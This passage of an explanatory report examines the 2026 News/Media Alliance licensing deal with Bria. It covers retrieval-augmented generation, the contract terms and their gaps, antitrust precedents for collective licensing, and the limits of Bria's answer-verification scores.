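# The News/Media Alliance's 2026 AI licensing deal with Bria

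## What did the News/Media Alliance and Bria agree in March 2026?

In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association for newspaper, magazine and digital publishers, agreed the terms of a licence for news text with Bria, an Israeli AI company. Any Alliance member that opts in allows Bria to draw on its articles when AI systems belonging to Bria's business customers answer questions. Bria keeps half of the revenue and pays the other half to publishers, in proportion to its own estimate of how much each one's articles contributed. All members get the same offer, but each publisher signs its own contract with Bria, as the Alliance explains to its members.

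The announcement came on 24 March, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), a running list of lawsuits and licensing deals kept by the British trade paper Press Gazette. Three days later, *News/Media Alliance Partners with Bria on AI Licensing Model* (2026) reported the news to the picture industry, where Bria was better known. The notice came from CEPIC, a trade body to which Bria belongs. Publishers could already sign a contract, but the News/Media Alliance described the system that would use their articles, now called Bria Exchange, as still in development.

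Reports of the deal usually give the figure 2,200, which is the Alliance's approximate membership and so the number of organisations that may sign. The announcement did not sign any of them up. A member has to request and sign an authorisation form, and a publisher outside the Alliance has to become a member first. Bria's brochure for members, *From the content AI takes* (2026), uses the same figure to argue that Bria is building "at scale from day one", but the scale depends on how many publishers sign. By October 2026 the Alliance was putting its membership at "over 2,000", in News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta Demanding It Withdraw New Harmful Terms* (2026).

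### The Alliance and Bria

The Alliance exists mainly to represent publishers before Congress, the federal administration, state governments and the courts. It is also the parent of the American Press Institute, which supports local media with research and programmes. Much of its work now is fighting technology companies. In October 2026, besides the letter to Meta, the News/Media Alliance (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice to investigate Google's spam policies. Fourteen of its member publishers sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025, alleging that it had used their articles to train its models and to supply live answers. The Alliance has also filed a brief in the cases that more than a dozen news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over the same two uses, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief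 in news publisher suits*.

Danielle Coffey, the Alliance's president, called the Bria agreement a "reasonable, responsible alternative" to use without payment. She told Digiday, for *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue*, that she saw a chance of a healthy marketplace of many two-party agreements while the courts decide what AI companies owe. The Alliance had arranged one similar opt-in licence before, in March 2025, with ProRata, a start-up whose search tool answers questions from licensed articles.

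Bria worked with images before it moved into news. In 2023 the company, which Yair Adato co-founded and runs, released image-generating models trained on pictures licensed from Getty Images, Alamy, Envato and others. The timing helped, since Getty had sued Stability AI, another image-generation company, that February. Getty had also bought a minority stake in Bria in autumn 2022. It did not disclose the price, but Digiday's *Startup debuts new AI models trained on Getty Images and other content* notes that Getty's results for the third quarter of 2022 included a $2 million minority investment.

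From the start, Bria shared revenue equally with the owners of the pictures, and it built software to calculate each owner's share. Adato demonstrated the software for Digiday by typing "ocean sun". It generated an image and listed 621 pictures whose owners would earn money from it. For "blue rose", it listed 100. Adato compared the scheme to Spotify's tiny payments per stream but did not say how much a photographer could expect to receive.

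Bria says it has used this system to pay its data partners for over two years. That experience is relevant, but measuring influence is a different problem for images. There, Bria has to estimate how much each photograph in a large training collection influenced a new image, whereas for news it fetches particular articles when somebody asks a question, so it starts with a short list of candidates.

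Bria is a fairly small company. CTech's *Bria secures $40 million Series B to scale licensed AI content platform* put its total funding at $65 million after a round led by the investment firm Red Dot Capital, with Intel Capital among the other investors. By comparison, Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay a single publisher, News Corp, up to $50 million a year. In September 2025 Bright Pixel Capital invested a further, undisclosed sum in Bria. In the same announcement, Bria (2025) said it would extend its attribution software, which credits sources, to music and text. The agreement with the Alliance followed six months later and was Bria's first move into licensing news and editorial content, according to Digiday.

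### How retrieval differs from training

The product and the payment scheme both depend on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment, and its predictions depend on billions of internal numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using a body of text before anyone uses the model. Inference is the process by which the finished model produces an answer. A model working from its training alone has no access to anything published since, and it cannot reliably show where a statement came from. RAG addresses both weaknesses by running a search before the model answers.

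Suppose an analyst at an insurance company asks an AI system which counties in Ohio have voted to restrict new data centres. Long before the question arrives, the system's operator has prepared a store of articles. Software splits each article into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a short passage is easier to match to a question than a long feature. A second, smaller model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores each vector in an index with its passage and the publisher, headline and date.

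When the analyst types the question, the smaller model turns that into a vector as well, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest to it. A common yardstick is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p,

similarity = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. Many systems also run an ordinary keyword search, since vectors can be poor at distinguishing one place name or figure from another. The system passes the best matches, say the top ten, to the language model with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. The model then writes a few sentences about the counties, citing the local papers that covered the votes. Its internal numbers don't change, and the system can run the search again if a colleague asks the same question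 tomorrow.

Bria's main offering to customers is grounding, which means tying an answer's statements to retrieved sources that support them. The brochure cites 81,000 interviews by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which unreliability was people's biggest concern about AI. Bria attributes the problem to a lack of authoritative sources, which is at best part of the explanation. A model can misinterpret a good passage, cite it for something it does not support, or fill a gap with inaccurately reproduced training text, and a newspaper's own mistake will carry over into the answer. Retrieval does let an auditor check the answer against the passages the system fetched.

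Training leaves much less to check. The developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and slightly adjusts its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. A single article changes a vast number of them by tiny amounts, and millions of other documents change the same ones. Models do sometimes memorise a passage and reproduce it, but ordinarily nobody can tell from an answer which articles contributed to it. The developer also doesn't have to return to the article each time the model answers. This makes a fee for access the natural form of payment. Press Gazette notes 2024 reports that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year to license their content for training.

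Retrieval, on the other hand, happens with each search and can leave a record of the question, the passages fetched and their owners. A company can count retrievals and base payments on them, and Bria says it logs every use. The count doesn't settle how much each owner deserves, since a system may fetch ten passages and base its answer on two, but it gives the parties a basis for dividing payments. Retrieval also makes it easier for a publisher to leave. An operator can delete an article from an index to keep it out of later searches, whereas removing it from a trained model may require retraining.

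RAG can draw on any collection of documents. Press accounts tend to describe it as a search of the web, as Digiday did when its report on the Bria deal mentioned AI models that "mine the web for information", and some products do work that way. When The New York Times sued the answer engine Perplexity in December 2025, it complained that Perplexity used RAG to crawl the internet and take articles from behind the paper's paywall. Bria's collection is text that publishers have licensed to it, so each passage has an owner whom Bria has agreed to pay. But if no paper in a particular Ohio county has signed up, the collection may have nothing on that county's vote, and the analyst will get a less complete answer unless the insurer's system also searches elsewhere.

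### Why small publishers seldom have deals of their own

Large publishers can sell to AI companies without a trade association's help. Press Gazette's list of direct deals includes News Corp, The New York Times, The Washington Post, Condé Nast, Hearst and the Associated Press, while many of the smaller publishers on it joined through revenue-sharing programmes such as ProRata's. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) that the market for training licences remained "largely limited" to high-profile news sources and to companies like Getty that can assemble large amounts of content. When Google began recruiting news organisations for an AI licensing project in 2025, it planned to start with about 20 national outlets, according to Bloomberg's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025).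 Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, said OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, in *When it comes to AI companies*, an article from the Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre.

Part of the reason is cost. If each of 2,200 publishers negotiated with each of the five largest US technology companies, they would have to work through 11,000 contracts. A small paper may have no lawyer available for even one, and the AI company may spend more on the negotiation than the paper's archive is worth to it. A template requires just as many signatures, but the lawyers negotiate the wording only once. Coffey emphasized this when explaining the Bria deal, saying that the appeal of collective deals was their "sheer practicality". The saving matters to buyers too, because a bank or hospital group that wants news in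 its internal AI tools is unlikely to approach publishers one at a time. Large news organizations were still the first to enter this market, and Digiday lists The Economist, the Financial Times and the Associated Press among those already selling to businesses.

The harder problem is that publishers have little leverage. David Buttle, a consultant who formerly worked for the Financial Times, told the Reuters Institute that news publishers are fragmented while the other side of the market consists of "a handful of players with endless resources". A large AI company loses very little when one small publisher refuses to license. A paper that is alone in covering its county has content nobody else can supply, but few customers will ask about any one county. Waiting doesn't look promising either. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (2026), the media journalist Pete Pachal warned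 publishers still hoping for a deal that "the line may have stopped moving", since the big agreements seemed to be slowing down. Three weeks earlier, in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (2026), he had described a real market forming for content used at inference, with the buyers setting the price.

The obvious remedy is for publishers to bargain together, but this has proved difficult. IAC, the parent company of the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, once tried to form a coalition to negotiate AI licences. The attempt failed because of "conflicting business incentives within the industry", the Columbia Journalism Review reported, citing Axios. A publisher that can get a good price alone has little reason to share its bargaining power with hundreds that cannot. Dotdash Meredith went on to sign with OpenAI by itself.

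Danish publishers have been more united, with almost all of the country's news industry negotiating through one organisation, DPCMO. It has secured interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets they display, but even this unity did not produce a contract with OpenAI. DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026, a month before the Alliance and Bria announced their licence.

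The Alliance's programme is a much looser arrangement than the Danish one. It aims to reduce the cost of making a deal but does little to increase publishers' leverage. Members may have some collective bargaining power with Bria, which is new to text and needs a catalogue to sell, but the licence gives them no new leverage over OpenAI or Google. Participation is voluntary, and members remain free to make their own agreements with any AI company. A publisher that finds Bria's terms too low can stay out, but the programme doesn't oblige other members to do the same.

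## What does a publisher sign, and what can it still control?

To join, a member first fills in a request form on the News/Media Alliance's website. It can then see the key terms of Bria's offer and an authorisation form to sign. It can also ask for review copies of the full agreements at the same time, and the Alliance tells members that asking commits them to nothing. A publisher joins by signing the short form, so it could do so without reading the full agreements. That would be a mistake, because the clauses that cause trouble in a licensing contract, on how to end it and who pays when something goes wrong, tend to be in the full version.

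The News/Media Alliance also has a general sign-up form for its licensing programme, which includes the earlier ProRata licence. Applicants who qualify get an email with details of their participation. The Alliance calls these agreements "pre-negotiated" and takes no fee or share of what publishers earn from them, but it stands to gain members because only members can take part.

From then on the contract is between the publisher and Bria, although Coffey described the arrangement to Digiday as "kind of a triangular relationship". If Bria paid late or used an article outside the licence, the publisher would ordinarily have to pursue the claim on its own.

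A publisher that reads the terms and turns them down still can't publish them, because the Alliance's confidentiality rule covers every agreement it makes available to a member. The rule bars disclosure to "any third party" unless the Alliance specifies otherwise. Contracts of this kind usually make an exception for a company's own lawyers, but a publisher may want to confirm that before sending the papers to outside counsel. Coffey declined to give Digiday the detailed terms, calling them "very fair". Outsiders therefore know only what the Alliance and Bria have said about the contract, and both want publishers to sign it.

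### What the licence covers

The licence covers a newspaper's text but not its photographs or video, as the News/Media Alliance's description mentions only "textual content". The Alliance also announced that the product is based on participating publishers' "owned content", which narrows the licence further. A local daily may fill much of its space with agency reports, syndicated columns and freelance work to which it holds only limited rights, so it would have to separate its own reporting from the rest before supplying anything.

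The licence is also non-exclusive, so a publisher can supply the same article to Bria, ProRata and a bank that subscribes directly. Publishers choose which content to include, so a trade magazine might offer its news reports but hold back the price data that its subscribers pay for.

A sublicence is a permission that a licensee passes on to somebody else. Under the programme, Bria can sublicense its AI system to business customers as a white-label product, which they offer under their own names. A software firm could build a research assistant for lawyers on Bria's system and sell it under the firm's own brand, and the lawyers might never see the name Bria. According to Bria, end users get no direct access to the licensed content and nobody can download it without restriction. But the publisher has no contract with the software firm or the lawyers, so it relies on Bria to pass on its restrictions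 and enforce them.

### Who sets the terms?

Bria and the Alliance describe publishers' control over the terms differently. In its overview for members, Bria writes that "Publishers set the terms" and decide which content to make available, which uses to permit, and which customers or whole sectors may have access. Bria's *Text Partnerships*, a web page for prospective suppliers of text, adds that terms "can be updated or revoked". The Alliance, however, tells the same publishers that the agreement is final and "cannot be altered".

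Probably both are right, and Bria is using "terms" loosely. On this reading, every publisher signs the same contract, which gives each of them a set of controls. A business weekly in Ohio, for example, could leave out its subscriber-only newsletter, refuse certain uses, and block an insurer that already pays for access to its site, but it could not strike out a liability clause or negotiate a larger share of the revenue. It could change its settings later without amending the contract, because the contract would already allow such changes.

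Bria's overview supports this reading. It says that all members participate on "the same commercial terms", which would be untrue if each could negotiate. It also says that Bria enforces access policies "programmatically", which sounds like software settings. The News/Media Alliance's warning is weak evidence of how much choice Bria's system gives, because the Alliance attached the same sentence to the ProRata licence when that was the only one on offer. But only someone who has read the contract could confirm that the controls are contractual rights, which Bria could not remove by redesigning a settings page.

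Part of Bria's sales pitch is harder to reconcile with the Alliance's account. The overview ends with the claim that "the terms are being set now" and that publishers who participate early will help define what is fair. But the Alliance and Bria had already settled the terms of this licence. Early participants sign the same document as everyone else, though they might influence a later version or general market practice.

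A publisher that sells subscriptions to companies could lose that income if the same companies got the gist of its articles through an AI system. Bria's answer is to let publishers exclude customers, telling them to "carve out any customer you already serve directly". This is easy when the customer buys from Bria, because the publisher can work from its own list of subscribers without knowing who Bria's clients are. Bria and the Alliance both declined to name any clients to Digiday.

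White-label sales complicate blocking. Bria's chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, told Digiday that its clients include companies that build AI assistants and platforms for running AI agents, and such companies generally sell to other businesses. If the Ohio weekly blocks the insurer, the insurer could still buy an assistant that uses Bria's system from a software firm. To enforce the block, Bria would have to either know which of the firm's customers is asking each question or withhold the weekly's articles from the firm altogether. The first option requires identifying information from the firm, and under the second the weekly would lose revenue from all the assistant's other users. Bria has not said publicly which it would do.

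### What only the contract can answer

Bria tells publishers who ask whether they can leave that they can "adjust or withdraw participation" and that opting out is "part of the structure". Its reply doesn't specify how much notice a publisher has to give, which could be anything from a day to the remainder of a fixed term. Bria also doesn't say whether a customer that has built a product around the collection may keep using a publisher's articles until the customer's subscription runs out. Sublicences often outlive the main licence for a while because customers want to know that their supply won't end suddenly.

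When a publisher withdraws, copies of its articles may remain as full text, separate passages and vectors in an index, and customers may have saved answers that quote or paraphrase them. A withdrawal clause could cover all of these or only the index. Neither Bria nor the Alliance has published which copies Bria must delete, how soon, or whether it must certify the deletion. Bria would still need to keep some records to calculate the publisher's final payment.

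Audit rights matter more here than in most licences, because Bria both reports the revenue and calculates each publisher's share of it. A publisher paid a flat annual fee can check the payment by looking at its bank account. *Verification Infrastructure for Enterprise AI*, Bria's product page for Bria Exchange, describes a log of every query that records the time, the user, the AI system and the sources used. A compliance team can export the log, but Bria presents this as a feature for customers. It promises publishers reports on which of their stories AI systems cite, how often and in which industries. Such reports would be useful, and Bria is right that publishers seldom get them from AI companies, but the figures would still be Bria's own. An audit right would let a publisher or its accountant inspect the records behind them. Few small papers could afford an accountant for this, so it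 would make more sense for the Alliance to arrange one audit for all of them, though neither party has announced one.

Liability could arise in at least two ways. An AI system might garble a court report, name the wrong person as a fraudster, and cite the newspaper as its source. Or the newspaper might supply an article that a freelancer owns, and the freelancer might sue. The public descriptions of the deal don't cover either situation. Licensors commonly promise that they own what they license and agree to cover the licensee's losses if they don't, which is called an indemnity. Bria advertises "full IP indemnity" to protect customers of its existing products against intellectual-property claims. If it does the same for news, it has a reason to seek matching protection from publishers. For a small paper, an indemnity without a cap could easily cost more than the licence would ever earn.

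The last gap is training. Bria and the Alliance both describe a licence for retrieval, and Bria adds that the content is "not extracted once during model training". The deal may well exclude training, as these descriptions suggest, but a description of the intended use is weaker than a clause forbidding other uses. On its page for text partners, Bria offers its attribution technology for retrieval, training and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of text), so the company has evidently considered licensing text for all three. Horesh says Bria's clients include developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build. A careful publisher would want a ban on training that also binds those clients and covers the passages Bria's system sends them.

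Members can find out about all of this by requesting the long agreements, but the confidentiality rule bars them from sharing it with the press or with publishers outside the Alliance.

### In what sense the licence is collective

The Alliance says in its list of frequently asked questions that the licences are collective "in that they are offered to all NMA members". Only the offer is collective, because each publisher holds its rights until it signs and then grants them directly to Bria.

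In copyright, "collective" often means a stronger arrangement, in which a collective management organisation negotiates for its members, licenses their work, collects the money and distributes it. In music, for example, a radio station pays such an organisation for the right to play almost anything. The RSL Collective, which launched in September 2025, wants to do this for online publishing. It offers AI companies a blanket licence, which covers all its members' content for a single price. Its co-founder Doug Leeds told the Reuters Institute that it had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press and USA Today, as well as Reddit and Wikipedia. They were still reviewing its licensing plan, which was not yet active.

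RSL members could keep some control by withdrawing particular content or declining a licence with a particular AI company. An AI company that wanted RSL's catalogue would negotiate once, with the collective, whereas Bria needs each publisher to sign separately and gets no articles from those that don't.

SPUR, at the other end of the range, is a coalition founded by the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian and other large British media companies. It develops shared technical standards and a licensing framework, but leaves its members to make their own deals. The Alliance does more than SPUR, because it has found a buyer and agreed a complete contract, including the price. It still does much less than RSL, since it neither grants the rights nor handles the money.

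### Competitors who license together

American publishers that want to go further have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the courts have long read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They use two main tests. They treat some kinds of agreement, above all price-fixing between competitors, as per se violations, which means they presume harm and don't consider justifications. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining the participants' market power and weighing the damage to competition against the benefits. The choice of test often decides the case. A losing defendant pays three times the damage it caused, and the government can also bring criminal charges.

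Newspapers compete for readers and advertising, and AI licensing makes them competing suppliers of text as well. If they agreed on a minimum price for that text, they would risk a per se antitrust case. The leading authority on when copyright owners may still sell together is Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS, which the Supreme Court decided in 1979. ASCAP and BMI sold broadcasters blanket licences to millions of songs, usually for a percentage of the broadcaster's revenue. CBS argued that this was price-fixing because composers who would otherwise compete were charging one price through a common agent, and an appeals court agreed.

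The Supreme Court reversed. It accepted that composers had literally joined together to set a price, but held that the rule of reason should apply. Negotiating with thousands of composers before each television broadcast, or policing their rights afterwards, was not realistic. The blanket licence gave a network immediate access to the whole repertoire, which no composer could sell alone, so the Court considered it to some extent a new product. Composers also remained free to license their songs individually. The appeals court then upheld the blanket licence in 1980 because CBS had not shown that such direct deals were impractical.

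The decision does not protect every joint price. Three years later, in Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society, the Supreme Court held that a group of doctors had engaged in ordinary price-fixing, even though they had agreed only on the maximum fees they would charge patients covered by certain insurance plans. The doctors cited the music case, but the Court rejected the comparison because each doctor was still selling the same separate service as before.

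The Bria licence has much in common with the ASCAP and BMI licences that survived legal challenge. It is non-exclusive, covers many small rights that would be expensive to buy one at a time, and provides a searchable collection of articles from many publishers, which no single paper can supply. It is milder in one way, because the Alliance doesn't sell anything and each publisher decides for itself whether to accept. Independent decisions to accept the same standard offer are not an agreement between competitors. But ASCAP and BMI operated under court decrees that limited their conduct, and the Alliance's programme has no such supervision.

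Individual contracts don't entirely remove the risk of a price-fixing claim. The template sets the same price for every member, half of revenue. Competitors can reach an agreement through their trade association as well as directly, so a hostile lawyer might argue that the members fixed the split together. The best reply is that no member promised another to insist on it. Each can accept less from another AI company or demand more, and Bria sets its own prices to customers. It is also hard to see who would complain, since Bria, the only buyer under the contract, agreed to the terms. The claim would be stronger if members had agreed to refuse any AI company that offered less than half.

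In announcing the licence, the Alliance cited payment, lower transaction costs and help for small publishers. The parties have not presented the structure as a way round antitrust law. The Alliance's earlier comments to the Justice Department, submitted after a workshop on competition in AI, were mostly about Google's market power (News/Media Alliance, 2024). In them, the Alliance asked the government to encourage "voluntary collective licensing initiatives" but did not request an exemption for publishers.

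The Alliance had earlier campaigned for the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2018 to let news publishers bargain jointly with the largest online platforms. Early versions would also have protected publishers that withheld their content together, and bargaining leverage comes mainly from that power to refuse. Later versions excluded the biggest newspaper companies and added arbitration for cases where the two sides could not agree on a price. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2022 and again in 2023. In December 2022, supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, Meta threatened to remove news from its platforms, and congressional leaders left it out. Neither chamber ever voted on it. Bria would have been far too small for the bill to cover.

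The idea returned in March 2026, four days before the Alliance announced its deal, when the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI providers "without incurring antitrust liability". *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that, without legislation, such bargaining could raise concerns under existing law. But the administration also said the legislation should not address when an AI company needs a licence. Publishers could then propose a price together, but an AI company that believed it needed no permission could ignore them.

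Federal guidance is also missing. In December 2024 the government withdrew guidelines from 2000 that explained how the antitrust authorities assessed collaborations between competitors. The guidelines had given groups with no more than a fifth of their market some assurance against legal challenge, though never to price-fixers. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement and listed joint licensing as an example of a topic that might need guidance.

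The National Association of Broadcasters (2026), which represents American radio and television stations, took up the invitation and asked for a safe harbour, meaning conduct the authorities would leave alone. It would cover joint licensing where an industry is fragmented, there is little evidence of market power, and the collaboration brings benefits such as lower transaction costs. The association argued that AI companies may not bother to license local stations one by one, so some deals would never happen without coordination. This is plausible and close to Coffey's case for a template. But a template already saves much of the cost of negotiating, which weakens the argument that competitors also need to bargain as a group. The market power condition could also be difficult, because an association that bargained for most of the country's newspapers might have a great deal of power over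 a national AI company, even though a town's only newspaper has little.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* (2026) lists trade associations and licensing arrangements among the collaborations that can benefit consumers, but warns that they can also mask per se antitrust violations. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, state attorneys general, who can bring antitrust cases themselves, worried about companies combining so closely that they become "mergers in all but name". An optional, non-exclusive licence ties companies together far less closely than that.

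Congress had not settled the related copyright questions when Giella (2026) wrote *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* in late November 2026. She described copyright as the part of federal AI policy that remained unclear and thought the Congress that convenes in January might take it up.

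## How does a licensed article end up in a company's AI answer?

After a publisher signs up and chooses which articles to include, their text joins the collection that Bria Exchange searches. A bank or software company connects its own AI system to Bria Exchange, and passages from the collection can then appear in that system's answers. Bria's product page, which describes this design, still offers only early access and gives no test results.

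### Connecting a company's AI system

Customers can connect in two ways. One is an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies in a fixed format. The customer's developers write code that sends a question to Bria's servers and uses the reply.

The other is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic developed it, as CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* explains. An MCP server lists its functions, such as searching licensed news, in a form that a language model can read. The model can then call the search when a question seems to need it. With an API, programmers usually decide in advance when the system will consult Bria, whereas MCP can leave that decision to the model. The decision affects publishers' income, because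 they earn nothing when the model answers from its training without searching.

Bria says its product works with any language model, needs no retraining and typically takes less than a day to connect. The customer chooses which subjects to search. The product page lists finance, law, science and medicine, and news, but the Alliance is the only content partner it names. In its overview for members, Bria (2026) called news the first field and said the others would follow. A bank that wants earnings data or case law as well as news would need to ask what the collection contains.

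It is also not entirely clear whether licensed articles are used to write the answer or only to check it. The News/Media Alliance describes a system that uses licensed content to formulate responses, which is ordinary RAG. Bria's product page describes something closer to a checking layer, which finds supporting evidence "before the response is delivered" and tells the customer's system what to do with the answer. In that case, a model could draft its answer from its training or the bank's own files, and Bria Exchange would then look for articles that support it. The product may well do both. The difference matters a good deal to publishers, because an article found after a sentence was written did not inform it.

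### Three scores and a decision

Each answer comes with three scores. The Evidence Coverage Ratio is the percentage of the answer's claims that the evidence supports. The Source Confidence Index rates the authority of the sources. The Verification Score is supposed to measure how defensible the answer is overall. It presumably draws on the other two, but Bria gives no formula for it or for the index.

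The coverage ratio is simple by comparison:

Evidence Coverage Ratio = supported claims ÷ all claims

To calculate the ratio, software has to split the answer into separate claims and compare each one with the retrieved passages. If an answer makes five claims and the passages support four, the ratio is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

Bria Exchange then returns one of three decisions: Pass lets the answer through, Review sends it to a person, and Block stops it. The customer can configure the thresholds. Suppose a bank passes answers with coverage of at least 90%, reviews those between 50% and 90%, and blocks the rest. The answer with 80% coverage would go to a person. These thresholds are made up for illustration, as Bria doesn't publish defaults, and a bank could perhaps base the decision on the Verification Score instead of coverage.

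Percentages are a slightly awkward way to judge short answers. With five claims, the score jumps from 80% to 100%, so a 90% threshold requires every claim to have support. Only an answer with at least ten claims can pass with one unsupported. The score also depends on how the software counts claims. If four of five claims have support and the software splits one of those four in two, the same answer scores five out of six, or 83%. A simple ratio also gives every claim equal weight, even if the reader will act only on the unsupported one.

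### One question at a bank

Vered Horesh of Bria gave Digiday the example of a financial services copilot, an assistant built into workplace software, that cites licensed journalism when it summarises market conditions. A loan officer in Ohio, for instance, might ask the bank's assistant about the market for office buildings in Cleveland.

The assistant sends the question to Bria Exchange, which searches the articles of participating publishers, leaving out any that have blocked the bank. It finds three reports in a business weekly and one in a daily paper. The assistant's answer makes five claims:

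- Office vacancies rose over the summer.
- A lender has foreclosed on a downtown tower.
- The city has approved the conversion of an older block into flats.
- A large landlord is looking for a buyer.
- Rents will fall further next year.

The articles support the first four claims. No article contains a rent forecast, so the model added the fifth. Coverage is 80%, so the decision under the bank's rule is Review.

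The bank designs the screen, so it decides what the loan officer sees next. It might hold the answer until an analyst has looked at it, or show it immediately with a warning. For each source, Bria supplies the name, publication date, rights status and a relevance score. The assistant can turn these details into a citation under the answer. Bria does not supply the article itself, because it has promised publishers not to give end users direct access to their articles.

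That promise protects the weekly's subscription income, but it could make the analyst's job harder. The citation details Bria lists don't include the supporting passage, so an analyst without a subscription might know which article reported the foreclosure but be unable to read it.

Meanwhile, Bria Exchange logs the time, the user, the AI system, the sources, the scores and the decision, so a compliance officer could pull up every answer that went to review in October. Bria also needs a record of use to bill the bank according to how much content it uses and to calculate how much to pay the publishers.

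The weekly learns much less than the bank does. Bria's promised reports might show that financial companies' AI systems cited its foreclosure story 40 times in a month, but Bria does not promise to identify the companies or share what their staff asked. Those questions could be more valuable than the citation counts. The speakers in CJR's report want publishers to use protocols such as MCP themselves, partly because queries can expose "data voids", subjects people ask about but that have little reliable information. If loan officers across Ohio keep asking about next year's rents and getting no sourced answer, the weekly has an obvious article to commission. But a bank has good reasons to keep its employees' questions private, and under this arrangement the weekly has no direct connection to the bank.

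### Does a high score mean that the answer is right?

Bria calls the product "verification infrastructure", but a coverage ratio can't fully verify an answer. It measures whether the answer agrees with certain articles, which may be wrong, out of date, or about something slightly different.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of the last problem. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. One question was about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant seafarers. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but models answered from English-language maritime sources that gave 10–12%. A checker comparing their answer with the source they used would have found full support for it, even though it was the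 wrong answer to the question.

The checker can also be wrong about what a source supports. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested automated checkers on 29,320 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The top score was 79.5%, from a system that combines several models and was built by Hobbs and Hinson's company, Genstrata. The best single model roughly tied with it. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing would score 50%. Two commercial models each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. Summaries of full-length news articles, which are close to what Bria has to check, were harder still, and the six models with the best overall averages scored between 64% and 68% on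 them.

Error rates like these have a surprisingly large effect on whole answers. Suppose that Bria's checker accepted 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones, and that its errors were independent of one another. The Cleveland answer would pass the bank's 90% threshold only if the checker accepted all five claims, including the unsupported forecast. The probability of that is

0.89⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 0.21

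so about one in five such answers would reach the loan officer without review. An answer whose five claims all had support would pass with probability 0.89⁵, or about 56%, and the bank's analysts would have to look at the other 44% for no reason. Hobbs and Hinson note that false alarms of this kind cost experts time and teach people to ignore the checker. Bria's software may be better than the models they tested, but a bank would want to see its error rates before choosing a threshold.

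The coverage ratio also depends on what counts as support. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four American clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98% of its claims. Another model, acting as judge, rated nearly all of those claims as at least partly supported by their quotations, but only 37% of all the claims as fully supported. Its answers could therefore earn a coverage ratio of about 98% or 37%, depending on whether partial support counts. When only full support counted, the best models reached 72–78%.

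The low figure makes Claude's answers look worse than they probably were. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the guideline sections Claude had read, full support rose to 85%. Most of the missing evidence was in those sections, but Claude had quoted too little of it. A bank comparing Bria's ratio with a competitor's would learn very little unless both companies said how they count half-supported claims.

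Bria has a conflict of interest in its Source Confidence Index because it sells access to the sources it rates. Low ratings could send more answers to human review and make the collection look less valuable, so Bria has a reason to be generous. But a bank that keeps finding mistakes in answers that skipped review can stop using the product, which gives Bria a reason to be strict too. Customers could better judge whether the ratings are fair if they knew what the index measures. It could reasonably include a publisher's record of corrections and knowledge of the subject, but fame would be a poor measure. On a foreclosure in Cleveland, the local business weekly is probably more reliable than a national paper that mentions it in passing.

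Bria tells publishers that a regional paper with authoritative reporting earns on the same basis as a national one. If Bria also used the index to choose which passages to retrieve, an index that favoured famous titles would undermine that promise.

### Do trusted sources make answers more accurate?

Retrieval clearly helps chatbots answer questions about the news. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, on questions where guessing would get 20%. The test was easier than it could have been in some respects. The BBC is easy to find online, and when the researchers repeated the exercise for one day without multiple-choice options, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points on average. The chatbots also searched the open web, so the study didn't test whether a collection of licensed or trusted sources does better.

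Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, compared chatbots that used the public information site of Japan's National Cancer Center with chatbots that used Google results and chatbots that had only their training. They asked 62 cancer questions in Japanese, half of which the official site covered. Clinicians then checked the answers for hallucinations, defined as invented or unsubstantiated statements and anything that risked medical harm.

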